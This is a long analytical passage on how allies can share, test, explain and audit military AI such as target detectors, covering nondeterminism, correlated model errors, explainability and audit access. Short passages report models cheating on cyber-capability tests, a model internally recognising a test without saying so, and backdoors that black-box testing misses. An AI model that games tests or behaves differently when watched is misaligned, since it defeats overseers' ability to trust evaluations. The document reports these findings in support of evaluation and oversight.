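Two allies can give identical copies of a model the same input and get different outputs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a simple demonstration. The company gave a large language model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model set to always pick the highest-scoring next word, which should remove all chance from the output. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

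The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model performs an enormous number of additions for every word. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. One user's output can therefore depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

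Most of these differences are far too small to notice, but when two possible next words have almost equal scores, rounding can decide which one the model produces. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Each later word depended on the words before it, so small differences could grow.

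Two texts count as different if a single word changes, so the 80 texts do not amount to 80 errors. Both versions of the birthplace are correct, for example, because Queens is part of New York City. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) likewise points out that swapping "the" for "that" need not make a right answer wrong. But some changes do affect the answer. In the paper's tests on a set of mathematics problems, accuracy varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points.

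Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, and all 1,000 texts then matched. The fix slowed the software. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimisation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the fix to SGLang, a popular program for running language models. But the same calculation can still give different results on another processor or with another software version, so two allies with different computers could each get repeatable outputs that did not match the other's.

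For a target detector, rounding should matter only when an object's score is almost exactly at the reporting threshold. It is a much smaller worry than unfamiliar terrain. An ally's choices in setting up the system can make a bigger difference:

- **Precision.** An operator can save memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer digits. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government platform for comparing language models, warns that some hosting companies may do this without saying so.
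- **Input length.** *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosting companies set different limits on how much text the same model could take in. With a low limit, a model might not be able to read the whole of a long report.
- **Access to tools.** Some AI systems can call other software, for example to check a map. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (2026) found that one program for running models rejected such requests by default. Another accepted them but returned the model's call as ordinary text, so a system that expected a proper call would not have carried it out.

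Timing can change what a system does. Eurasia Review's *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions*, an opinion article from October 2026, describes a hypothetical pair of allied unmanned systems. Each must verify a sensor track before recommending that the track be passed to another system. One finishes the check in time, but the other has a busier computer, misses the deadline and follows its fallback rule. Heat could have the same effect, because processors slow down when they get too hot, and a small drone has less cooling than a ship.

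Neither machine has malfunctioned, and whether the difference is dangerous depends on the fallback rule. A good rule would make the system wait, try another sensor or ask a person instead of passing the unverified track on. An ally that receives a model without its fallback rules, or writes its own rules, has a different system from the one the builder tested.

### Updates that arrive at different times

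Each ally approves software updates on its own schedule, so two allies may run different versions of a system for weeks or months. Until an ally installs an update, its system keeps any faults the update would have fixed, but its old test results may no longer apply if it installs the update at once.

An update can also help one user and harm another. Liezenga and colleagues gave their detectors extra training on drone pictures of Chinese cities. The detector that had scored best overall improved from 18.7 to 25.8 on pictures taken from the air, but fell from 29.7 to 21.9 on pictures taken from the ground. An air force would want that update, but an army that planned to mount the detector on its vehicles would not. If the builder announced only that the new version was better at spotting vehicles from drones, the army would not know that it had become worse at ground level.

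A system's behaviour can change even if nobody changes the model. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* found that Ollama, a program for running models, handled tool requests differently depending on which version was installed. When two allies' reports conflict, it is worth checking early whether both ran the same version of everything, including the surrounding software. They can do this only if each has kept a record of the versions it used.

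### When two allies' models agree

Allied systems can differ in many ways, but agreement between them is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes. The same applied to agreement between the two Patriot batteries in 2003.

Suppose two allies each have a model that correctly judges whether a vehicle is a tank 90 percent of the time. A commander initially thinks a vehicle is as likely to be a tank as not, and then both models report that it is a tank. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The commander can then be 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 99 percent, confident that it is a tank. If the models share all their errors, the second report adds no information, and the commander can be only 90 percent confident.

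If one model reports a tank and the other does not, the odds that there is a tank return to even, because the models are equally accurate. Lynch's commander would then know no more than before the reports arrived, unless there was some reason to trust one model more in that situation.

Software engineers had a similar hope for programs that different people wrote separately. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to each write a program that decided from radar echoes whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project with one another. They then ran the 27 finished programs through a million random tests. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed fewer than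 one test in 100.

But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed. Some students had made the same mistake in geometry, such as considering only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Programs from both universities shared these faults.

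Knight and Leveson tested only one fairly small program and warned that the result might not extend to others. They thought using several versions could still improve reliability, though by less than if the versions' errors were independent. Supporters of the method criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, argues that for software that must almost never fail, experiments cannot establish that separate versions fail independently.

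Today's language models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, against the 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. More accurate models may therefore be worse at catching one another's mistakes.

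*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found an even stronger pattern, with models choosing the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, on average, on questions they got wrong. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of them, but the vote gave no way to tell which model was right.

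Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For human forecasters, Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. The models are now old, and some may have seen the outcomes in training, but leaving out the questions where this was suspected barely changed the result.

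If the errors of the two tank models had a correlation of 0.77, both would be right about 88 percent of the time and both wrong about 8 percent. They would agree in 96 percent of cases, compared with 82 percent if their errors were independent, but their agreement would justify only about 92 percent confidence instead of 99. An alliance whose members' models almost always agreed might take this as proof of quality, when it could equally mean that the models made the same mistakes.

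These studies concern language models. Two national target detectors might have less in common, but they would not necessarily be independent. Almost all the detectors in the study by Liezenga and colleagues were first trained on the same public collection of everyday photographs. Good camouflage may also fool both detectors. Allies can measure how much their errors overlap by running both models on the same labelled pictures and counting how often both get the same picture wrong. If the overlap is large, checking a detection with a different type of sensor, such as radar, is probably more useful than checking it with another image model.

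Sharing training data and labels should reduce contradictions between allies' reports, but it may also make the remaining errors more alike. Shared definitions still seem worthwhile, since two armies gain nothing from disagreeing about what counts as a tank. The case for sharing all the training data is weaker if commanders intend to use one ally's model to check another's.

### Replaying the same mission

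Eurasia Review proposes that NATO and AUKUS add a test of "behavioral equivalence" to their existing trials. Evaluators would record exactly what each ally has installed, including the model and software versions, numerical precision, processor, permissions and fallback rules. They would then replay the same mission inputs on each ally's hardware while varying the computer's load, power supply and temperature limits, and how quickly other software responds. They would change one condition at a time to find the cause of any difference, then several together to imitate real use.

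Each allied system must consistently obey the limits that its own state has set. For example, a system should never gain permission to act because a safety check timed out. The systems' outputs would not have to be identical. They could word a report differently, choose different acceptable reconnaissance routes, or act differently where their national rules of engagement differ. The evaluators would count forbidden actions, missed checks and unnecessary refusals, and measure how long each system took to recover.

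Such a test looks practical because allies could use invented missions, without having to share classified data or buy the same computers. Recording the time of each step would help engineers find where two systems first diverged. The test would be much more useful than a demonstration in which allied systems merely exchange messages. But allies would have to repeat it after any significant update, which could become expensive for systems that change every few weeks.

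A recording fits only the mission that produced it. If a drone tested on the recording turns left where the original turned right, the next recorded picture shows the wrong place. Evaluators could stop the test at the first such difference, or use a simulator to generate pictures that match the drone's choices. With a simulator, the result would also depend on how realistic the simulator was.

A pass would show that the safety limits held on the tested equipment, under the tested conditions, for the tested number of runs. The test could still miss a rare failure, or one that needed a combination of heat, load and delay that nobody had tried. A pass also would not show that the systems' decisions were right. If every ally's copy mistook the same bus for a missile launcher, the replay would record perfect agreement. The evaluators would need missions with known correct answers to catch that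 mistake. They would also need missions that match the places, seasons and sensors each member expects, to find out whether the system suits that member.

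## What must an ally understand about a system, and can explanations supply it?

A replay test measures how a system behaves over many recorded missions, but someone who receives a single report from an ally's system has to decide whether to believe that one report. Explainability is the degree to which a person can get a correct and usable account of why a system produced an output. Such an account would help, but different people who deal with the report need different accounts, and some need good records more than insight into how the model works.

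### What different people need to know

Suppose one ally's image model reports a missile launcher beside a road, and another ally's headquarters has to decide what to do about it.

| Who | What they need to know | What could tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | When to doubt the output | A confidence figure, a warning that the picture is unusual, a list of known failures |
| Commander | What the report rests on and how certain it is | The sources, the confidence figure and any checks by people |
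| Legal adviser | What the system counts as a launcher, and what it ignores | The definitions of its labels and the stated limits on its use |
| Investigator | What happened, and in what order | Logs of inputs, versions, settings, outputs and human actions |
| Parliament | Who answers for the result | A named office and the rules that give it authority |

The operator would gain most from seeing how the model reached its conclusion, but the legal adviser might gain very little. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, points out that a system could find and hit enemy vehicles reliably while taking no account of civilians nearby. An explanation of how it recognised a vehicle would not reveal this omission, but one sentence in its documentation would. Similarly, the British board that investigated the loss of the Tornado in 2003 worked largely from classification criteria, IFF codes, training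 and orders.

*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece, Cerutti and colleagues, 2019) lists six kinds of people who need explanations of a system: its creators, its operators, people who make decisions using its outputs, people affected by those decisions, people whose personal data was used to train it, and people who examine it afterwards. In an alliance, they may all live in different countries. The creators, who can explain the most, work for the builder state, while the person who must decide works for the relying state.

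Their solution is a single package of information with three layers, from which each person takes what they need. The first, traceability, ties the output to what happened inside the model. The second, justification, links features of the input to the conclusion. The third, assurance, covers the policies the system must follow. In their example, software watching a marketplace through security cameras detects what looks like violence. Audio from the same place includes rhythmic chanting, and a person who knows the region recognises a harmless dance. The first layer would highlight the violent-looking movements, and seeing only those might make the false alarm more convincing. The third would show whether anyone had considered a harmless explanation.

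Much of this package is ordinary record-keeping. For each version of a model, the builder can write one document covering the model's purpose, the definitions of its labels, the origin of its training and test pictures, its error rates in different conditions and its known failures. Software companies often call this a model card. A separate record of each output includes the input, the time, the software version, the settings and what people did next. An investigator could learn from these records that version 4.2 gave a bus a launcher score of 0.87 at 06:40, but not why it did. Explanation techniques are meant to supply the reason.

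### A partner's camera and a camouflaged vehicle

Between 2016 and 2021, the US Army Research Laboratory and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory ran a joint research programme called DAIS ITA with an IBM-led consortium of companies and universities. One of its aims was to help soldiers judge an unfamiliar AI system that belonged to a coalition partner. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an analyst watching enemy activity through the coalition's forward sensors, including a camera connected to a neural network that distinguishes types of enemy vehicle. A partner may own this service, and the analyst may never have trained with it.

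The network identifies a vehicle, and its explanation highlights the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different vehicles, so he or she doubts the identification. A second vehicle has a pattern that was not in the training data. The system warns that the picture is unfamiliar, and the analyst disregards its answer. Tomsett and colleagues call the example "somewhat contrived", but it shows what each technique is for.

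Highlighting techniques estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output. One method covers small patches of a picture in turn and measures how far the system's score for its original answer falls each time. Another traces that score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. The result is usually a heat map laid over the picture.

A heat map shows which pixels influenced the model, but not what the model took from them. If a tank's turret lights up, the model may have responded to its shape, its colour or the netting draped over it. The map can also be wrong. Researchers can check it by scrambling everything the model has learned. If the map barely changes, it cannot have been showing what the model learned. Tomsett and colleagues note that some techniques have failed basic checks. Researchers have proposed scores for the quality of heat maps, but DAIS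 ITA's *Final Report* (2021) calls the existing ones "highly unreliable", because different scores produced inconsistent rankings for the same picture and model. The programme also studied how enemies could use a system's explanations to design attacks on it. That risk gives the state that built the system a security reason to share fewer explanations.

The warning about the second vehicle depends on a different technique. An ordinary classifier divides 100 percent among the classes it has learned, so a model that has learned only tanks and trucks will call a bus one or the other, perhaps with a high score. One alternative, evidential learning, trains the model to output an amount of evidence for each class. If there are *K* classes and the evidence adds up to *E*, then

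share of belief left uncommitted = *K* / (*K* + *E*).

Suppose a blurred picture produces 49 units of evidence for a tank and 49 for a truck. The uncommitted share is 2 / (2 + 98), or 2 percent. The model's training data included many pictures like this one, but the picture is too blurred to show which vehicle it is. A vehicle in new camouflage might produce no evidence for either class, so the uncommitted share would be 2 / 2, or 100 percent. The odds between tank and truck are even in both cases, but the analyst should get a sharper picture in the first case and avoid using this model in the second. Statisticians call the uncertainty about the blurred picture aleatoric and the uncertainty about the unfamiliar vehicle epistemic.

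Estimates of epistemic uncertainty are hard to check. Tomsett and colleagues explain that they depend so heavily on engineers' starting assumptions that it is difficult even to define a correct estimate. *From Pixel Understanding to Semantic Insight* (2026), a review of detection systems, warns that a model can be accurate on average but give misleading confidence scores when a sensor is degraded or the surroundings are new. An ally is especially likely to meet those conditions.

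People also reason badly with probabilities. They tend to ignore base rates, for example. Tomsett and colleagues cite evidence that counts of events are easier to understand, so "of 20 reports like this one, about 16 were right" is probably better than "confidence 0.8". The builder should also give the base rate in its tests, so that an ally can adjust the count for a place where targets are rarer.

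### What the programme built and tested

*Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams* (Braines, Cerutti and colleagues, 2020) describes Cogni-Sketch, a program in which people and AI services from different partners share information on a common diagram. In one demonstration, a user connects the feed from a British nightclub camera to a model that recognises human activities. The model had been trained on a general collection of videos and often classified the scene as "shotput" and "hammer throw". The user could mark both activities as normal for that camera, and later services would ignore them.

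This is a quick way to adapt a model that nobody has time to retrain. But if someone in the nightclub really did throw something, the model might again label it shot put, and the system would discard the warning. The user found the problem by comparing the outputs with a familiar scene and did not need a heat map.

Braines and colleagues also wanted to show users how uncertain each result was, and counted trust in the partner supplying the feed as one source of uncertainty. That is sensible, though a headquarters might find it awkward to display a low trust rating for an ally. In *An Experimentation Platform for Explainable Coalition Situational Understanding*, Barrett-Powell, Furby and colleagues (2020) used flags on a map to show which country owned each sensor. When their software detected a shooting, the explanation highlighted the gunman and not a man walking past. In *Coalition Situational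 Understanding Via Adaptive, Trusted and Resilient Distributed Artificial Intelligence Analytics*, Preece, Braines and colleagues (2021) later combined several of the programme's tools in a case study of a coordinated urban attack, based on NATO's Anglova exercise.

Some demonstrations used real video and sound from live exercises, which gives some evidence that the parts worked together, but there is much less evidence that they helped anyone. Both Braines and colleagues and Barrett-Powell and colleagues left experiments with users for later. The programme did ask people which explanations they preferred, though people can prefer an explanation that does not help them decide well. They preferred similar examples for pictures and sound, and LIME for text. LIME makes many altered copies of an input and uses the changes in the output to estimate which words mattered.

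Soldiers representing parts of a US–UK brigade also tried related software that recorded the reasons behind each part of a plan. DAIS ITA reports anecdotal evidence that the software helped them find inconsistencies. The programme rated its tests of heat-map scores at level 1 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, and its software for recognising patterns of events at level 3 to 4. This was basic research, so an ally cannot treat it as proof that explanations make a partner's AI safe to use.

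### Language models' accounts of themselves

Many of today's language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. These steps are themselves output, and nothing guarantees that they determined the answer, even when they look like an ideal explanation. For example, a staff officer might read that a model recommends the northern route because a bridge on the southern one cannot carry tanks. The officer can make a rough check by removing the sentence about the bridge from the input and running the model again. If it still recommends the northern route, the bridge was probably not decisive, although the input might contain other good reasons for the same choice.

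Written reasoning may also be becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the American AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An ally that adopts a more capable model may therefore get an explanation that leaves out more of what produced the answer.

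Researchers can also study the model's internal activity directly. As a language model works, it represents information as long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a list in ordinary words and a second copy to rebuild the list from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. Leaving out important information makes the list harder to rebuild, so the descriptions should come to include more of what the numbers represent.

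Training does not explicitly reward the descriptions for being faithful, so a phrase could in principle help the second copy rebuild the numbers while misleading a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked their case studies with other methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the technique helped them find cases where internal activity indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, though this did not appear in its written output. This matters to an ally because test results are weaker evidence if a model can recognise a test and behaves differently in it.

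Lindsey reports that Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems built on translation tools, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

Some researchers are more hopeful about a full explanation. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a single unit's activity) in one large language model have one main job. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important advance but thinks some reactions were exaggerated. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual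 neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Even if most neurons have a clear job, a staff officer would still need to know how a great many of them combined to produce one recommendation. These methods also require access to the model's internals, which a state that receives only reports lacks.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

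An explanation may lead people to accept more of a system's outputs without helping them tell the correct ones from the incorrect ones. Suppose that, without explanations, an analyst accepts 80 percent of a system's correct reports and 60 percent of its incorrect ones. With explanations, the analyst accepts 90 percent of both.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right reports accepted | 72 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
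| Wrong reports accepted | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 76 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

The analyst now makes more correct decisions, so the explanations would look successful in a simple trial. But the analyst no longer distinguishes right reports from wrong ones, and accepts three more errors than before. If each error could lead to a strike on the wrong vehicle, the explanations may have done harm. A useful experiment must therefore measure acceptance of right reports and acceptance of wrong reports separately.

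Few experiments so far have measured whether explanations help people know when to reject a machine's advice. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) tested awareness instead. In it, 48 people with an average age of about 22 played a game with a machine teammate, with and without explanations of its behaviour. Explanations in the form of a decision tree, a chart of if-then rules, made people significantly better at predicting what the machine would do next. Explanations made no significant difference to how well people perceived their surroundings, apparently because watching the game was enough. The result is encouraging for allies who have to work beside an unfamiliar robot, but a decision tree gives a much fuller account of a machine's behaviour than a heat map does.

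Some evidence on stated uncertainty comes from driving. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (2022) cites an experiment in which telling people beforehand how likely an automated car was to malfunction prevented a temporary loss of trust when it did. In another, drivers who could see how uncertain the car was spent more time on other tasks, yet took back control more quickly. This looks like calibrated trust, because they relied on the car more when it was safe to do so and less when it was not. But unlike a driver, who soon sees whether the car has handled a situation safely, an analyst may never learn whether a distant vehicle was really a launcher.

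Tomsett and colleagues warn that explanations have made people trust older decision aids too much, and that some studies suggest the same for AI. People can also trust a system too little, like the Israeli personnel who tended to reject an AI system's targeting advice. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) try to correct the user's reliance directly, with software that watches how a person uses an automatic system and gives a cue when that person seems to trust it too much or too little. They tried four kinds of cue with 116 people who used a simulated drone to look for potholes. The drone's reliability could change with the weather. Such software would need good information about how reliability varies, so an ally would first have to test the system in its own conditions.

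### Knowing a system by experience

Wood doubts that trust depends on explanations. Military dogs are opaque and sometimes disobey, but their handlers trust them because they have worked with the dogs long enough to sense when something is wrong. A pet owner may also trust the animal more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing less about why it behaves as it does. Wood argues that soldiers should be handlers of opaque AI systems and bear responsibility for what the systems do.

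The handlers would be present while engineers trained the system. They would learn what data it used, see its mistakes and how the engineers corrected them, and try to trick or break it. They would then accompany it into the field and help repair it afterwards. Explanations could help a handler who already had this experience, but they could also create a false sense of security. Wood thinks an explanation that turns out to be wrong may damage trust more than no explanation, because without one it is at least clear that people must judge for themselves.

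The history of Patriot gives this view some support. Its crews lacked practice in spotting false alarms, and a heat map would not have replaced that practice. But experience teaches handlers only about the errors they notice, and a detector's false alarm is easier to miss than a dog's disobedience. An update can also make old experience misleading. Wood accepts that the analogy has limits. For example, bad training affects only one dog, but one faulty AI system may run on many networked weapons at once.

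Wood writes that "you cannot simply buy an AI" and expect to use it responsibly, which is the main difficulty for allies. If that is right, a state that had no part in training a system should not operate it straight away. Tomsett and colleagues argue that coalitions may form in a hurry and soldiers will have to use partners' systems they have had no time to learn, so the systems must communicate their own limits. The preparation Wood describes is better, but allies may be unable to avoid the situation that concerns Tomsett and colleagues.

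A state that joins late could borrow the builder's experienced operators along with the system, but it would then rely on their judgement, and they might answer to different national rules. It could also run the system for several weeks on scenes where its own analysts knew the right answers, without acting on the outputs. This would take longer than reading an explanation, but it would teach the analysts how the system failed on their own terrain.

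A state that receives only a system's reports cannot become familiar with the system, but it can track how often the reports are right. Suppose it checks 100 reports that each claimed 80 percent confidence and finds that 60 were right. Chance alone would rarely move the result more than about eight points from 80, so the system is overconfident in that state's conditions. The state's officers can use this knowledge without seeing inside the model, provided that they can check enough reports against what actually happened and that the builder tells them when the version changes.

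Experience in one mission also may not carry over to another. Wood notes that a peacekeeping force could find a highly lethal drone untrustworthy while an army at war trusted it. An ally with a different mission may be right not to trust a system, even if the builder's handlers are right to trust it for their own purposes.

### What should accompany a target report

Suppose the report about the launcher reaches an ally whose forces have never used the model. The following package would answer most of the questions in the first table without revealing how the model works. Its entries are invented.

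| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | One possible mobile missile launcher beside a road, with coordinates; produced by a machine |
| Definition | "Launcher" includes empty launchers; the model cannot tell real ones from decoys |
| Source | Satellite photograph taken at 06:10; sensor details withheld |
| Version and settings | Model 4.2, with the versions of the surrounding software and a link to the model's documentation |
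| Score and threshold | 0.87; the builder reports anything above 0.80 |
| Record in tests | Of 100 reports with similar scores, 72 were right, where one object in ten was a launcher |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Snow on the ground; few snowy pictures in training |
| Main alternative | Fuel tanker |
| Human check | One analyst looked at the photograph after seeing the model's answer, and agreed |
| Other evidence | None yet; a second model agreed, but it learned from the same pictures |
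| Not assessed | Civilians, protected buildings, friendly forces |
| Suggested use | To direct another sensor; not enough on its own for a strike |
| Responsibility | The duty officer who released the report, with a contact for questions and corrections |
| Log | Input, output and human actions kept for a stated period under a reference number |

The receiving headquarters can use the model's test record to adjust the figure for its own area. If only one object in 50 there is a launcher, and the model otherwise performs as it did in the tests, a report with this score would be right about 32 percent of the time instead of 72. The snow is a reason to trust the report even less. The analyst's agreement is further evidence, but weaker than if the analyst had studied the photograph before seeing the model's answer.

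A heat map could go with the package if trials had shown that it helped analysts catch errors. Where the builder has to keep something secret, as with the sensor here, it should note the omission in the entry, because a recipient might otherwise think a gap meant there was nothing to report. The definitions, test results and known failures need to be written only once per version, so software could fill in most of the form. A commander with a minute to decide should see the finding, the test record, the unfamiliar conditions and the suggested use first. The legal adviser can read the rest, as can an investigator if there is an investigation.

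## What can an ally check without being shown everything?

An ally that received the report about the missile launcher would have to take the builder's word for most of the information that came with it. The ally could not tell whether version 4.2 had produced the report, or whether 72 of 100 similar reports had been right. An audit checks claims like these. It has three parts: a claim, evidence that bears on the claim, and an auditor other than the builder who compares the two.

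The evidence an ally needs depends on the claim. To check that a model finds nine in ten launchers in summer, the ally can show it pictures of launchers. To check that the model is the same one that was tested in May, the ally needs a way to identify software. To check that nobody trained the model on the ally's pictures, the ally needs training records, and running the model on more pictures would do little to settle the question.

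Who conducts the audit also matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI, in which lead auditors have no direct financial stake in the company and no auditor's pay depends on the result. The builder state's test laboratory may be independent of the contractor but not of the government that wants its allies to adopt the system. The relying state's engineers have no such motive, but they usually start with the least access.

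### Six kinds of access

| Access | What an ally can establish | What the builder exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the builder says about the system's purpose, test results and known failures, and whether its statements are consistent | Little, if it removes sensitive details, though a list of failures would help an enemy |
| Test queries | How the system performs on inputs that the ally chose | How good the system is, and where it fails |
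| Logs | Which version ran, with what settings, and what people did with the output | Past missions, sensors and working habits |
| Training-data summaries | Which terrain, seasons and vehicles the model learned from, and so where it is likely to be weak | What the builder's intelligence services have been able to photograph |
| Model weights (the numbers a model has learned) | How the model works inside, and how it behaves after changes | Enough to copy the model or search it for weaknesses |
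| Development process | Whether the builder followed its own procedures and reported its bad results | Methods, suppliers and internal disagreements |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares what evaluators of commercial language models gain from deeper access. With black-box access, evaluators can only send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the score it gives each possible next word. These numbers allow more accurate estimates of performance, but an evaluator could also use them to work out the model's size and structure.

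White-box access lets evaluators retrain the model and inspect all of its internal activity, which can uncover abilities that queries miss. This access could also help a dishonest evaluator reconstruct parts of the model. A builder can reduce that risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting evaluators run tests remotely.

An ally does not have to work down the table in order. If it wants to know whether a detector works in northern Norway, it will learn more from a few thousand queries with Norwegian pictures than from the weights. But one kind of access can make another more useful. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the early access helped CAISI understand how the system fitted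 together. CAISI later found two new security flaws, and an attack that exploited them worked about half the time.

Logs can show whether a model cheated to get its test score. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding models cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability. An auditor who saw only the scores would not know which ones came from cheating.

Brundage and colleagues sort audits of AI companies into four levels by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the first level, auditors query a system for a few weeks and take most of the company's statements at face value. At the second, they spend months repeating a sample of the company's own tests, reading samples of its logs and interviewing its staff. This lets them catch carelessness and selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud. The third level gives several teams access to everything for years, and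 the fourth adds checks that should withstand deliberate deception.

The first level costs an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, the second about $1 million or more, and the third and fourth several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues stress that these figures are very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible, although heavy investment might make both possible during 2027.

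Brundage and colleagues suggest that the fourth level of audit may eventually be necessary for agreements between rivals such as the United States and China. Allies can usually rely on a lower level, because a friendly government is more likely to have overlooked a weakness or reported only its best results than to have forged its records. A second-level audit can catch the first two problems. Its price covers a company's wider practices as well as its models, so auditing a single target detector might cost less. But the ally would have to pay again whenever the system changed substantially. Brundage and colleagues want every audit conclusion to state which version and settings it applies to, and to expire when those change.

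### What a run of clean tests can show

Test queries are often the easiest kind of access to get, but it takes a great many of them to show that a failure is rare. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An auditor who has seen *n* clean trials can ask how high *p* could be before such a run became implausible. Statisticians commonly draw the line at a chance of 5 percent, so

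(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 / *n*. After 100 such trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, an ally needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If there is one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7 / *n*, and the ally needs about 4,700 trials in all.

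An ordinary target detector makes mistakes often enough that an ally can estimate its error rate from a few hundred pictures. The rule matters for failures that should almost never happen, such as classifying a friendly aircraft as a missile or ignoring an order to stop.

The bound holds only for conditions like those in the trials. If 60 of the 3,000 test pictures show snow, the ally has only 60 trials without a failure in snow, and the failure rate there could still be about 5 percent. The trials must also be independent. Three thousand consecutive frames from one drone flight show much the same scene, so they may provide little more evidence than a few separate pictures.

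Testing of this kind can miss hidden behaviour, because a system may behave well in every trial and differently in circumstances the trials did not include. Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, meaning behaviour that someone has deliberately planted in a model. OpenAI likewise cautioned, in a September revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. More queries of the same kind would not solve this problem. An ally worried about hidden behaviour needs deeper access, or good reasons to trust the people who built the system.

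### Checking a system while its builder keeps its secrets

The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* describes NATO members' data as fragmented and selectively shared, and calls for trust frameworks that use verifiable technical measures. Several such measures exist for AI models, and each lets an ally check one thing about a model while the builder keeps the rest secret.

**Signed fingerprints** let an ally confirm that it has the version that passed the tests. The builder puts the model's file through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, the fingerprint. Changing a single number in the model produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file that produces the same string. The builder then signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and the ally checks the signature with a matching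 public key. Software companies routinely sign updates this way, so the method is mature and cheap. The fingerprint should also cover the settings and surrounding software.

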